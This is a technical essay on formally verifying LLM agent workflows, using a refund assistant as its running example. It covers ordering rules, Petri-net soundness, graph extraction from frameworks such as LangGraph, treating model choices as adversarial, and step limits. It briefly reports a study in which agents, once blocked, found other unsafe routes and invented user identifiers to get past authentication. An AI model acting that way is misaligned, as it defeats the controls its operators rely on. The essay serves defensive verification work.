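One of the 15 rules that Xavier and colleagues tested covers software releases:

`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

F means "eventually", so the rule requires an approval to follow a deployment. The rule is based on the change-management controls in SOC 2, an auditing standard. Approval is normally required so that somebody looks at a release before it goes out, but a team that deploys on Monday and gets approval on Tuesday satisfies this rule.

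In practice it is even more lenient. No finite trace can refute "eventually", so Agentproof reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before the approval. Compare it with a rule that forbids deployment before the first approval:

| What happens | Published rule | No deployment before approval |
|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | passes | passes |
| deploy, approve | passes | fails |
| deploy | passes | fails |
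| approve, deploy, deploy | fails | passes |

The two rules agree only on the first line. (A team might want a fresh approval for every deployment, in which case the last line should fail, but the published rule doesn't enforce that either.)

This confuses two standard patterns, precedence and response. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett compiled a catalogue of such patterns after examining over 500 specifications, according to the lecture slides *SPECS Patterns*. In Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, "S responds to P" is `[](P -> <>S)`, where `[]` means always and `<>` means eventually. "S precedes P" is `!P W S`, where `!` means not and `W` is "weak until". This means P doesn't happen until S does, and if S never happens, neither does P.

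The release rule should therefore be `!deploy W approve`, and the shop's rule is `!large_refund W approved`. The weak until operator, `W`, covers both options in the earlier wording of rule R. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread temporal logic, suggests that even experienced users may confuse weak until with ordinary until.

Agentproof's language can't express the precedence rule directly, because its "until" accepts only plain event names on either side and "not" is available only in rules that forbid an event altogether. When monitoring live runs, a developer could work around this by tagging every event except deployments with `not_deploy` and writing `not_deploy U tool:approve`. This behaves as a weak until, because Agentproof's "until" doesn't treat a missing approval as a violation. The static search can't use the tag because it derives its events from tool names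 and node kinds.

The limitation is in the language, not the method. The three-state automaton for the refund workflow is already a precedence rule, and the product handles it easily. The optional deletion search also enforces precedence if the approval step is a human node. Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their rules fit the language, but they concede that the same team wrote both, so a requirement that didn't fit was unlikely to come up. The release rule seems to be such a requirement, changed into the closest rule the language could express.

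### Parallel branches

The analysis so far covers runs that are at one node at a time. Many frameworks also let steps run in parallel, and then a reachability check can give the wrong answer.

Suppose the shop adds a fraud_check node and wants each refund to wait for both the fraud check and a person. The programmer needs a split that starts both branches and a join that waits for both results. If the programmer mistakenly makes the split a choice, decide starts only one branch, and the join at issue_refund waits for a result that never comes.

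None of the searches finds this, because they treat reaching issue_refund by one arrow as enough to carry out the step. Arrows lead from decide to ask_human and fraud_check, from both of those to issue_refund, and from there to end, so every node is reachable, every node has a route to end, and there are no dead ends.

Petri nets are an older formalism for systems with parallel parts. Van der Aalst's *Workflow Verification* explains how to use them for business processes. A state in a Petri net is a distribution of tokens over places. A step can happen only if each of its input places holds a token. The step removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

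Four places are enough to model the faulty refund workflow: ready, human_done, fraud_done and paid. A single token starts in ready. Either ask_human moves it to human_done or fraud_check moves it to fraud_done. But issue_refund needs a token in both human_done and fraud_done, so the run is stuck after one move.

The opposite mistake is worse for the shop. If the split starts both branches but issue_refund runs whenever either result arrives, the customer gets the $250 twice. If the fraud check finishes first, the first payment goes out before anyone has approved it. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the SurfSense project, where a step that should have waited for two branches ran once for each.

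A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place, one end place and everything else on some path between them. Van der Aalst calls it sound if it meets three requirements:

1. From every state a run can reach, it can still reach the end.
2. When a token arrives at the end, no tokens remain anywhere else.
3. Every step can happen in at least one run.

The stuck refund can't reach the end, and `issue_refund` can never happen. In the double refund, the first token reaches the end while another is still on its way.

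To test soundness, van der Aalst adds a step that carries a token from the end place back to the start, so that the process can repeat. The original net is sound exactly when the extended net is live and bounded. Live means that, whatever has happened so far, every step can still happen later. Bounded means that the number of tokens in each place never exceeds some fixed limit. Like the graph searches, the test assumes that any branch may be taken at each choice. Van der Aalst's reason was that nobody can fully model a manager's judgment, which also applies to a language model that picks a branch.

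Soundness is harder to check than reachability because each extra parallel branch can double the number of token distributions. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022), in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, proved that the general problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which roughly means the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the net.

Ordinary workflows usually avoid this problem. A net is free-choice if steps that compete for a token always have the same input places, and an algorithm can decide soundness for such nets in polynomial time. When van der Aalst surveyed the commercial workflow systems available at the time, only one allowed nets that weren't free-choice. Most processes also had fewer than 100 tasks and fewer than 200,000 states, so a tool could search every state.

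Van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues show in *Soundness of Workflow Nets* that no algorithm can decide soundness for every net if steps can cancel work in progress elsewhere. A developer can avoid this problem by capping the number of tokens, which makes the set of states finite.

Mismatched splits and joins are common enough to justify checking for them. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 business process models in which at least 10% had errors. In a widely used set of 604 models from the software company SAP, 20.9% had errors, many of which came from closing one type of split with another type of join. The Agentproof benchmark can't provide base rates like these, although these rates describe business processes drawn long before such processes included language models.

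Developers can also avoid writing the joins by hand. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a language in which a developer writes a single specification of which agent sends what to whom, and a program derives each agent's part from it. The derived parts cannot deadlock, but the paper leaves open what happens when a call to a model never returns.

Soundness concerns only the movement of tokens, so a sound workflow can still mishandle data. Suppose the programmer has fixed the split and the join, but ask_human and fraud_check both store their result in a variable called `decision`. Staff reject the refund, but the fraud check finishes a moment later and overwrites their "no" with "OK", so the refund goes out. Chen and colleagues found a closely related bug in the LlamaIndex framework, where parallel branches conflicted over a shared slot for a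 person's response. APSIS catches the simplest cases by looking for two steps that can run at the same time and write to the same variable, with no rule for merging the values.

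## Whether the checked graph matches the running program

Every search described so far starts from a list of nodes and arrows. In a real project, that list usually comes from an extractor, a program that builds a graph from a workflow's source code or from the objects the code creates. If the extractor misses a move the workflow can make, a checker may prove that no large refund goes out without approval even though the running program can send one unapproved.

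### Extra arrows and missing arrows

Xavier and colleagues call an extractor correct if every node in the graph corresponds to a step in the program, every step has a node, and an arrow joins two nodes exactly when the program can go from the first step to the second.

Rule R requires less than this. It forbids something from happening in any trace, so the graph can be an over-approximation, which allows all the program's traces and perhaps some impossible ones. An extra arrow at worst causes a false alarm for this rule, but the check can miss a $250 refund if the graph leaves out an arrow.

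Extra arrows can make other checks miss errors, however. The backward search from the end node tests whether a way out exists, and a false arrow can create one that isn't in the program. If an extractor wrongly connects the email assistant's stranded drafting step to the sending step, the checker misses the dead end. Similarly, APSIS, the analyzer from Chen and colleagues, treats two steps as able to run in parallel only if neither can reach the other, so a false arrow between them can hide a conflict over a shared variable. A checker could in principle keep two graphs, one with every arrow that might exist, for rules like R, and one with only the certain arrows, for proving that a way out exists.

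### How LangGraph chooses the next node

In LangGraph, the checked graph can easily differ from the running program. A developer can declare an arrow by calling `add_edge`, but a node can also set the next node during the run by returning a `Command` object with that node's name in its `goto` field. The example in LangChain's *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command* has no declared arrows between its three nodes, yet each run moves from the first node to one of the others.

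Developers can list a node's possible destinations in the function's return annotation or in a parameter called `destinations`. LangChain's *add_node* reference page warns that the parameter affects how LangGraph draws the graph, not how the graph runs. LangChain's *Graph API* describes the annotation in much the same way, and Python doesn't enforce annotations.

Suppose `decide` returns a `Command`, and its annotation lists `ask_human`, `small_refund` and `send_reply`. A programmer later adds a shortcut for loyal customers that goes straight to `large_refund`, but forgets to update the annotation. An extractor that relies on the annotation still produces the old graph. The deletion check passes, and loyal customers get large refunds that nobody approved.

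The cautious alternative is to assume that `goto` can lead to any node in the graph, since LangChain allows this. But then every `Command` node has an arrow straight to `large_refund`, so the check raises an alarm whether or not the code is correct.

Tools can return a `Command` too. In the forum thread *ToolNode returns Command.goto cause wrong graph in studio*, FlyingCarlos posted code for a research assistant whose tool passes work to a planner this way. The assistant ran correctly, but its diagram looked wrong. The code declares no arrow out of the tool step and none into the planner. A checker that read only declared arrows would wrongly report the tool step as a dead end and the planner as unreachable, and would miss any forbidden route through the planner. The suggested fix was to declare the destination, which corrects the drawing.

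A checker can misinterpret a graph even when all the arrows are right. LangChain warns that `Command` adds an arrow without replacing the declared ones, so the program follows the new arrow as well as the declared ones. Suppose `ask_human` still has a declared arrow to `approved` from an earlier version, and now returns a `Command` that leads to `refused` when staff say no. After a "no", both nodes run and the program refunds the $250. The deletion check still passes because the refund went through `approved`. APSIS has a rule that catches this kind of double routing.

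Conditional arrows tend to produce the opposite error from `Command`, where a missing declaration removes arrows from the drawing. An ordinary Python function reads the state and returns the name of the next node. If the developer doesn't declare the function's possible results, the drawing includes an arrow to every node, according to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*.

### Subgraphs, errors and retries

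LangGraph lets a node contain a subgraph, and a step inside that subgraph can jump to a node in the parent graph. An extractor that draws the subgraph as a box with a single exit misses the jump. If the shop moved its approval steps into a subgraph, one of them could jump to `large_refund` before anyone had answered.

Failures create more paths. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes error handlers, which run after a failing step has used up its retries. A handler can send the run to another node, and a single default handler can cover a whole graph. LlamaIndex's *Retry steps* describes a similar catch-all handler. For a checker, each handler is an extra arrow out of every step it covers. Suppose the shop doesn't want customers to wait when its approval service is down, so a programmer gives `ask_human` a handler that continues to `large_refund`. Rule R is then broken whenever the service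 is down. According to IBM's documentation, a developer using watsonx Orchestrate can instead name an error branch as an edge of the flow, which makes the branch much easier for an extractor to find.

In the graph, a retry is an arrow from a step back to itself. LangGraph reruns the whole node and discards the failed attempt's changes to the state, but it can't reverse a payment. If `large_refund` pays $250 then crashes before finishing, a retry may pay again. LangChain recommends sending the payment service a fixed key so the service can recognize the repeat. The program has to save that key, or the data it comes from, before the payment step begins, because a key generated inside the step would be different on the second attempt.

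### Changing the graph during a run

Some frameworks let a program add agents or change transitions while it runs. Xavier and colleagues point out that a check made at deployment may not hold for the changed graph.

Paused runs cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the shop wants the customer to send the item back before it pays a large refund. At first, staff approve the refund after the parcel arrives, and later the shop moves approval to the front:

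- Old version: `wait_for_parcel`, `ask_human`, `approved`, `large_refund`
- New version: `ask_human`, `approved`, `wait_for_parcel`, `large_refund`

Both versions pass the deletion check. But if the shop switches versions while a run is waiting for a parcel, that run's next step becomes `large_refund` even though it has no approval. According to LangChain's documentation, a resumed run uses its saved state with the newly compiled graph, and developers may change arrows while runs are paused, as long as they don't rename or remove the node a run is about to enter.

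To find the problem, the checker would have to search the new graph from every node where an old run might be paused, as well as from the start node. Each search from a paused run's node would begin with the rule's automaton in the state that run had reached.

### Configuration files that leave things out

Many developers describe part of an agent in a configuration file, often in YAML, and write the rest in Python. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, defined a small formal language for agents, translated configuration files into it, and built a tool that reports anything missing from the result. The tool found at least one error in 786 of 835 configurations from GitHub (94.1%), and Liu calls these files "structurally incomplete".

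"Incomplete" here means that the file alone doesn't describe a whole agent, not that the agent is faulty. Over half the files were for CrewAI, a framework in which developers define tools in Python and the framework detects when an agent has finished. The most common error, found in 483 files, was that the agent had no tool for ending its loop. Liu found that 300 of those files relied on the framework to end the loop, 95 had a limit on iterations, and the other 88 had no visible way to stop.

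To measure precision, the share of reported errors that were real, Liu sampled 50 errors from files for other frameworks and searched the repositories for the items reported missing. In 27 cases (54%) the item really was missing. In the other 23, Python code or an environment setting supplied it. Precision depended heavily on the item, since 6 of 8 reports of a missing model name were correct but only 11 of 28 reports of a missing prompt were.

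Liu then extended the tool to read the Python code as well, which eliminated 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96%. On a larger sample of 175, which included CrewAI, precision rose from 51% to 100%. The 100% may be slightly too high, because Liu judged the CrewAI cases from general knowledge of the framework instead of inspecting each file.

Both samples contain only errors that the tool reported, so they can't show how many it missed. The 23 false alarms don't support Liu's conclusion that nearly half of production configurations are split between YAML and Python, because the sample was of reported errors, not configurations. The large increase in precision is still good evidence that an extractor needs to read the code.

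Liu's proofs have the same gap between the formal object and the running program. A computer has checked all 42 theorems, but they are about the formal language, and no proof shows that the translation from YAML is faithful. Such a proof would need an exact definition of what the YAML files mean, which the frameworks don't provide. Liu instead ran 125 tests, which all passed, although 60 tested basic operations such as AND and NOT.

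### How accurate are the extractors?

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof's extractors on 27 cases from four frameworks and compared the results with graphs they had annotated by hand. The extractors found every node and every arrow, with no extras. However, the cases were stubs, simplified stand-ins for real framework objects, so the results show only that the extractors handle the patterns their programmers had in mind. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well the extractors work across the variety of real projects.

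The extractors also have to identify what kind of step each node is, and they did this less well. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognizes a human step by looking for "human" in its name. It would treat a node called `manager_approval` as a model call, so the deletion check would raise a false alarm. Mistaking a model step for a human one is worse. If a model step called `humanize_record` rewrites each order in plain English before `decide`, it counts as a human step, so the deletion check passes even if large refunds can go out without anyone seeing them. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's own markers for pausing a run instead, and say that explicit labels from developers would be the most reliable.

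Extractors also differ in how they handle a destination they can't determine. APSIS assumes more possibilities, so that it reports a potential problem rather than missing one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for agent loops with no effective limit. IAL-Scan records such a destination as unresolved and draws no definite arrow, which avoids some false alarms but may miss real loops.

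Hou and colleagues also measured how much an extractor's knowledge of frameworks matters. On 264 projects, the full tool raised 74 alerts, of which 68 were real. Without its rules for how frameworks call tools and move between steps, it raised 276, of which 61 were real. The rise in false alarms, from 6 to 215, is more convincing than the drop in real findings, because the tool filters its results with a language model and the number of real findings varies between runs. Three runs of the full version found 68, 64 and 60.

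### Keeping the graph and the program together

The most direct remedy is to generate the program from the checked graph, which removes the need for an extractor. The generator then becomes part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The code inside each step must also have no other way to choose the next step, or the `Command` problem returns. Pydantic's graph library offers a partial remedy by taking a node's arrows from the return type of its function. An ordinary type checker can then flag a function that returns an undeclared successor, if somebody runs the checker.

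A team can also forbid changes to the graph after the check. This rules out adding agents during a run, which some systems are designed to do, and it doesn't help if the original graph was wrong. For example, even if LangGraph's nodes and declared arrows are frozen, `goto` can still jump to any node.

Rechecking after every change is more flexible, and the graph searches take only milliseconds. Xavier and colleagues suggest requiring the check in the pipeline that builds and releases the software. If a running program changes its own graph, it would have to wait for a new check before taking another step. The shop could keep the old version available for paused runs until they finish.

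A team can also compare the graph with logs of what the program did, a method that business-process researchers call conformance checking. In the refund workflow, a checker would replay each run's log on the graph and flag any move without an arrow. One such move shows that the graph is incomplete or the log is wrong. Even if 3,000 runs contain none, such moves could occur in up to about one run in 1,000, at 95% confidence and assuming that future runs resemble past ones. Logs also can't show that an arrow is unnecessary, because the situation that requires it may not have come up yet.

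Checking a move against the graph is more useful before the move than afterwards. If code blocks every move that has no arrow in the graph, it stops a run that tries to take a forgotten shortcut to `large_refund` before the customer is paid. Agentproof can enforce ordering rules in a similar way, by updating a rule's automaton after each event and blocking the run when the rule is broken. The guarantee then depends less on the extractor and more on whether the blocking code checks every move.

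## What can still be proved when the model picks the next step

Even when code blocks undeclared moves, the model still chooses the next step at any node with more than one declared move. At `decide`, it may pick `ask_human`, `issue_refund` or `send_reply`, so any proof about this node needs some assumption about the choice, though a very weak one is enough for rule R.

### Three readings of an unknown choice

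On the adversarial reading, the model may take any option the program permits, so a proof has to cover all of them. "Adversarial" doesn't mean the model is hostile. A model that misreads a message and picks `issue_refund` breaks rule R just as surely as one that follows an attacker's instructions. On the cooperative reading, the model takes a suitable option whenever one exists. On the probabilistic reading, each option has a probability, from which one can calculate how often things go wrong. (Older work on program proofs calls adversarial choice "demonic" and cooperative choice "angelic".)

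Suppose a customer wants $250 back and no code restricts the model's choice at `decide`. Rule R fails on the adversarial reading, because the model can go straight to `issue_refund`. It holds on the cooperative reading, because `ask_human` is available. On the probabilistic reading, it might hold in 99.8% of runs, but calculating that figure requires knowing the probabilities of the model's choices.

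Only the adversarial reading requires no knowledge of the model, because its proofs need only the list of permitted options, which a programmer wrote. A cooperative proof depends on the model's competence. A probabilistic proof depends on numbers that somebody has to measure and that may change with a new model version or a reworded prompt. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, rejects the probabilistic approach partly because it requires a faithful probabilistic model of the deployed language model, which companies that keep their models' weights private don't provide.

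### The over-approximation theorem

Take a real system and an abstract one, such as the running refund assistant and a graph of it. Suppose that every finite trace of the real system, described in the abstract system's terms, is also a trace of the abstract system. Then every safety property of the abstract system also holds in the real one. The proof is short:

1. Suppose some real run breaks the property.
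2. Since it is a safety property, some finite opening part of that run already breaks it beyond repair.
3. That opening part is also a trace of the abstract system, so the abstract system breaks the property too, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The phrase "in the abstract system's terms" is needed because the graph may record $250 only as "large", which is enough to check rule R but not a rule with a $200 limit.

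To prove that every finite trace of the real program has a match in the abstract system, it is enough to show that the two systems start in matching states and that whenever the real program can make a move, the abstract system has a matching move from the matching state. The match can then be built one move at a time, without comparing traces individually.

Xavier and colleagues prove that Agentproof's product search is sound. The search follows every path in the graph, whatever the model would choose at a branch, so it covers every run and probably some impossible ones. The proof assumes that the graph contains every move the program can make, which is false if a faulty extractor leaves one out.

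"Eventually" claims don't carry over in the same way, because step 2 of the proof fails for them. If a customer never gets a reply, no finite part of the run shows it. All four routes in the refund graph go through `send_reply`, but in the real program the payment service may never respond, which leaves the run waiting at `issue_refund` forever and the customer without a reply. Every move this run made still has an arrow in the graph. To cover such runs, the graph would have to allow an endless wait at `issue_refund`, and then "eventually a reply" would be false of the graph as well.

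"Can possibly" claims fail for a different reason. They require at least one run of a certain kind to exist, and the abstract system may have runs that the real one lacks. For example, the graph has a route to a $40 refund, but if a bug makes `issue_refund` reject every amount, no customer can get one. Only the negative version can be proved from the graph, because if the graph has no route to a step, the program has none either.

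For the theorem to apply to a system with a language model in it, three premises have to hold:

1. Code turns each of the model's outputs into one of a fixed set of choices.
2. Code rejects any output that fits none of them, and the abstract system includes whatever happens after a rejection.
3. Nothing outside the modeled state can cause the events that the property is about.

Rejecting unreadable answers is easy to get wrong. At `decide`, the model might write "refund half now and ask about the rest". If the code handles such answers by picking a default, and the default is `issue_refund`, the graph needs an arrow from `decide` to `issue_refund` for that case. A run can also have effects outside the modeled state. If the programmer gives `classify` a command-line tool so that the model can open attachments, and the payment service accepts commands from the same machine, a run could pay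 $250 while the graph shows it in `classify`.

If the premises hold, the conclusion doesn't depend on the model. The proof still applies if the shop switches to a cheaper model or receives a message with hidden instructions.

### The refund workflow with every branch open

The simplest abstraction of the refund workflow treats every arrow as possible, which causes the false alarm about small refunds. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that their search has this weakness wherever a branch condition rules out a path. They haven't measured how many false alarms result, and they suggest adding the conditions to the search.

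For the refund workflow, this takes two extra facts: whether the refund is above $100, and whether staff have approved it. A state is now a node plus these two facts, so a run might arrive at `issue_refund` in any of four conditions:

| Refund | Approval | Reachable without a guard | Reachable with a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or less | no | yes | yes |
| $100 or less | yes | yes | yes |
| above $100 | yes | yes | yes |
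| above $100 | no | yes | no |

Only the last row breaks rule R. The guard lets the code take either arrow into `issue_refund` only if the refund is at most $100 or an approval is on record. With the guard in place, the search never reaches the last row. It still finds small refunds without approval, but it now distinguishes them from large ones, so the false alarm disappears.

The proof does not limit the model's output. The model can still pick `issue_refund` for a $250 refund, but the code will block the call.

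If the programmer replaces the comparison with asking the model whether the refund is above $100, the model's answer is one more unknown choice. On the adversarial reading, both answers are possible for a $250 refund, so the search reaches the last row again. This time the alarm is real, because the program pays if the model ever answers "no", and no other check blocks the payment. That path to payment still exists even if the model answers correctly in 10,000 tests.

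A developer could tell the checker to assume that the model compares numbers correctly. The alarm would go away, but the result would be a cooperative proof, and the shop would be relying on the model for a comparison that one line of code can do.

### The loop as arbitrary sequences of calls

The loop version also has an abstract graph, though not a very informative one. In its central state, the program waits for the model. Each of the four tools has an arrow out of this state and back into it, and one more arrow leads to the end. Every sequence of tool calls is a path through this graph.

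Rule R fails. The shortest counterexample is a call to `issue_refund` for $250 as the model's first action. No rule that forbids some order of requests can hold here, because the graph contains a path with that order.

However, the tool's code runs between a refund request and the payment, and it can block the payment. Suppose that `ask_human` records an order as approved when staff say yes, and that no other code can write to this record. Suppose also that `issue_refund` pays only if the amount is at most $100 or the record shows an approval for that order. Then, at every point in every run, each refund over $100 paid so far came after an approval for its order.

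To prove it, one checks that the condition holds at the start and that no move can break it:

- At the start, the shop has paid nothing.
- `look_up_order` and `send_reply` change neither the payments nor the approvals.
- `ask_human` can add an approval but never makes a payment.
- `issue_refund` makes a large payment only if the approval is already there.
- Stopping changes nothing.

These few cases cover the million-odd sequences of ten calls and all the longer ones, because the argument doesn't depend on the order of the calls. Static analysis can therefore prove in advance that a condition holds under every plan, although, as Dantas and colleagues point out, it cannot verify a plan that an agent makes up as it runs.

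*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) bases an architecture on this kind of argument. Each agent can only propose a change. A central component, called the meta-agent, makes the change only if every condition on a checklist would still hold afterwards. Sterling proves that the conditions will still hold whatever the agents propose, even when a proposal results from hallucination, a hidden instruction in a document or a deliberate attack. The theorem has the usual limit that the system will also enforce a badly written condition, and it does not cover liveness.

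In one of Sterling's examples, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they cost $105,000. If both agents check the balance before either pays, both checks pass and the system overspends. The check and the payment must therefore be one indivisible step. Rule R avoids this problem because an approval never runs out and nobody can withdraw it. A daily limit on refunds would still have the problem, because models can request several tool calls at once.

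We can still prove the properties that the loop's tools and limits guarantee for every sequence of calls. If none of the four tools can change a delivery address, no run changes one. If the program stops after 20 calls and pays at most $100 per call without approval, no run can pay more than $2,000 without approval. The shop knows this limit before launch, even if it finds it too high. A monitor that records earlier calls can also enforce rules about their order.

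The same method can't show that the assistant asks staff when it should, refunds the right customers or answers anybody.

Dantas and colleagues report an example of this gap on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out transactions for users under written policies. Software intercepted up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block they often found another unsafe route, and they made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues want it repeated before anyone relies on the numbers. Still, it suggests that the adversarial reading is more realistic than it sounds, because the agents found the routes the rules had left open without any attacker involved.

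### Proofs that assume the model does its job

Some researchers try to prove more by making assumptions about what the model's steps do. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Each step has a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which should be true afterwards. For example, the step that drafts a reply might require an order record and have the postcondition that the message is not empty. The checker then tests whether the postconditions of earlier steps satisfy the preconditions of each later step.

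The proof assumes that if a step's precondition holds, running the model can produce a state in which the postcondition holds. This assumption, called LLMExec, is the cooperative reading because it requires only that a good outcome exists. Chaining such steps together shows that a workflow has at least one good run. Proving that every run is good would require assuming that the model always meets the postcondition.

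To prove rule R this way, we could give `decide` the postcondition "any refund above $100 goes to `ask_human` next", assume that the model always meets it, and give `ask_human` a similar postcondition about refusals. Rule R would then follow, but only because the assumptions already contain it, so the shop still wouldn't know whether the model will actually ask.

The Lean version of the assumption is also inconsistent. As printed, the axiom covers every step that anyone could define, including one with an impossible postcondition, such as a refund that is both above and below $100. For that step, it asserts that an impossible state exists. This is a contradiction, from which anything can be proved in Lean. The automated checks don't need to use the contradiction, but Lean can no longer rule out a proof that does. A simple repair would be to require proof that some state satisfies each step's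 postcondition.

Wang and colleagues call LLMExec a modeling assumption, not something they have measured, and describe the result as a check that the workflow is self-contained. It is quite useful as such a check. In one workflow, a step expected evidence in fields called `passages` and `summary`, but the previous step produced a field called `snippets`. In another, the steps referred to earlier findings but ran without access to the earlier conversation. Both faults lie in the workflows' instructions, not in how well the model follows them, and the checker found them without running anything. A workflow that fails the check may still produce correct answers.

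Workflows that passed the check also performed better. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 40 workflows and then compared three that passed with three that failed, on each of two benchmarks and with five models. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

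With only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference. The repairs are stronger evidence because they change one thing at a time. When Wang and colleagues gave the steps of a failing software workflow access to the earlier conversation, GPT-5.2's score rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

But even the passing workflows failed on about 42% of the software problems. In those runs, either some step didn't meet its postcondition or the postconditions left out something that the fix required. To find the step that caused a failure, Wang and colleagues compare the record of the run with the postconditions. Code can check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions in the workflows they tested, and another language model has to judge the remaining 158.

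A language model also wrote the conditions, based on each step's instructions. Wang and colleagues reviewed them by hand and found 36 errors (2.5%). Correcting these changed none of the verdicts, which is a good result for a design check. But 34 of the errors made a condition too permissive about the value of some variable, and in a rule about money, that kind of error could allow an unapproved refund.

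### Treating the model as an adversary

Dantas and colleagues review one framework that assumes nothing about the model's judgment. It treats the model as a nondeterministic oracle, a source of arbitrary answers, inside a finite state machine. Its rules cover memory, tool calls, add-on skills and human approval. They rate this work as having a high risk of bias, so its reported performance deserves caution, but it uses the same idea as the refund proof. This yields a proof only if the search covers every answer the oracle could give. Checking the log of a finished run against the same rules shows only whether that run followed them.

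Metere applies the adversarial reading to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that a model can use for a particular kind of task. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a website. The goal is to prove capability containment, meaning that the skill never uses a capability missing from its manifest.

The proof treats the scripts and the model separately. Scripts are ordinary programs, so an analyzer can work out every effect they might have. If it can't analyze part of a script, such as code that builds and runs more code, it assumes that any effect is possible. In Metere's example, the manifest for a skill that summarizes web pages lists two effects: contacting one site and reading from a cache folder. The analysis shows that the skill's script also writes to the folder, an effect missing from the manifest.

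No such analysis exists for the model. Metere instead sends all the model's tool calls through a single function that accepts only declared capabilities, and proves that no other call reaches the outside world, "regardless of the LLM-side's behaviour". The proof assumes that the program intercepts every call and that no code path bypasses the function.

The theorem is slightly weaker than the goal. Metere defines containment to mean that every capability in the record of a run is in the manifest, including capabilities in requests that the program denied. An adversarial model can therefore violate containment by requesting a capability that isn't in the manifest. The proof does establish that undeclared requests have no effect, which is the part a shop would care about.

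The released software also does less than the method described in the paper, since it scans scripts for text patterns instead of analyzing the whole program. A pattern for `requests.get`, for example, misses a script that first gives the function another name. Because the scanner may miss real effects, its output isn't an over-approximation, and the theorem about scripts doesn't apply to it.

A further check looks for sequences of calls in which the log and the actual effects disagree. Metere's example covers sequences of up to 100 calls, using a solver that can reason about many sequences at once. The released program checks sequences one at a time, which Metere considers practical for up to eight calls with ten capabilities. For 100 calls with the example's three capabilities, it would have to check about 10^60 sequences.

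Metere points out that containment also fails to prevent some harms. A model can reveal private information in an ordinary message without using any capability, and a staff member can approve something they should have refused.

For the refund assistant, containment would prove that the model can use only the four tools. This is useful, but it doesn't prove rule R, because `issue_refund` is one of those tools and an unapproved $250 refund uses only declared capabilities. Rule R could be proved only if the function that handles the calls also checked the amount and the approval record.

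## Termination and step limits

The refund loop could obey rule R in every run and still spend all night looking up order 1042 at the shop's expense. The shop therefore also wants to know that runs stop, which can mean four different things:

| Claim | In the refund assistant | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| It halts | Every run stops eventually | A number that falls at every step |
| It can reach an end | Some route leads to the end from wherever a run may be | A backward search |
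| It finishes the task | The customer gets the right refund and a reply | A check of the result |
| It halts within a budget | Every run stops within 20 calls | A counter that code enforces |

A run that halts within a budget also halts, but otherwise these claims are independent. The email assistant with the stranded drafting step halts on normal mail even though it cannot reach the end. A loop in which a model redrafts a reply until it rates the draft acceptable can always reach an end, but may never do so. A program that reviews every order a customer has ever placed will halt, but the number of steps is unknown until the customer writes in. An assistant that exits immediately meets every claim except that it finishes the task.

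Eventual termination is a liveness property, since no finite log can show that a run will never halt. If the run must halt within 20 calls, the requirement is a safety property, because a log containing a 21st call shows a violation. The over-approximation theorem therefore applies to the 20-call limit, and code can enforce it.

### Ranking functions

In a liveness proof for a loop, the shrinking quantity is usually a ranking function, which assigns each state a non-negative whole number that falls with each iteration. If the number starts at 12, the loop can run for at most 12 iterations. For the program that reviews old orders, the number of orders left to review is a ranking function.

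A ranking function must stay at or above zero as well as decrease at each step, because a number with no lower limit can fall forever. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), language models propose ranking functions and a verifier checks them. One example is a candidate that a model might propose but the verifier must reject, because its values can drop below zero. If a candidate passes, the proof holds regardless of where the candidate came from.

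The refund loop has no natural ranking function, because the model can look up the same order again and change nothing. A step counter provides one. With a limit of 20, the number of calls left starts at 20 and falls by one with each call, and the code stops the run at zero. Nothing the model writes can affect this number, so the proof of termination holds for any model.

Limits are harder to reason about if one step can reset another step's limit. Suppose the assistant gets three attempts to propose a refund and four to draft the reply. If all four drafts fail, the program goes back to the proposal and resets both limits. This increases the number of attempts left, so that number can't serve as a ranking function.

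Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove termination using a pair of numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. They compare pairs by repairs first, and by attempts only if the repairs are equal. Every attempt lowers the second number. Every repair raises the second but lowers the first, so the pair still falls, and a pair of whole numbers ordered this way can't fall forever. The maximum number of attempts is the attempt limit multiplied by one more than the repair limit, which can be calculated before the first run. With limits of seven attempts and two repairs, the maximum is 21 attempts.

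Bhardwaj and colleagues insist on a single repair limit for the whole run because they think two steps with separate limits could send work back to each other forever. That could happen only if something inside the loop restored those limits. Otherwise, every repair reduces the total number left, so the run still stops.

### Why no checker can decide every case

Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. This rules out a checker that works for every loop, with or without a limit. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker can't exist.

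This result depends on unlimited memory. A deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, and if it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat forever. A checker could in principle run the program until it halted or repeated a state.

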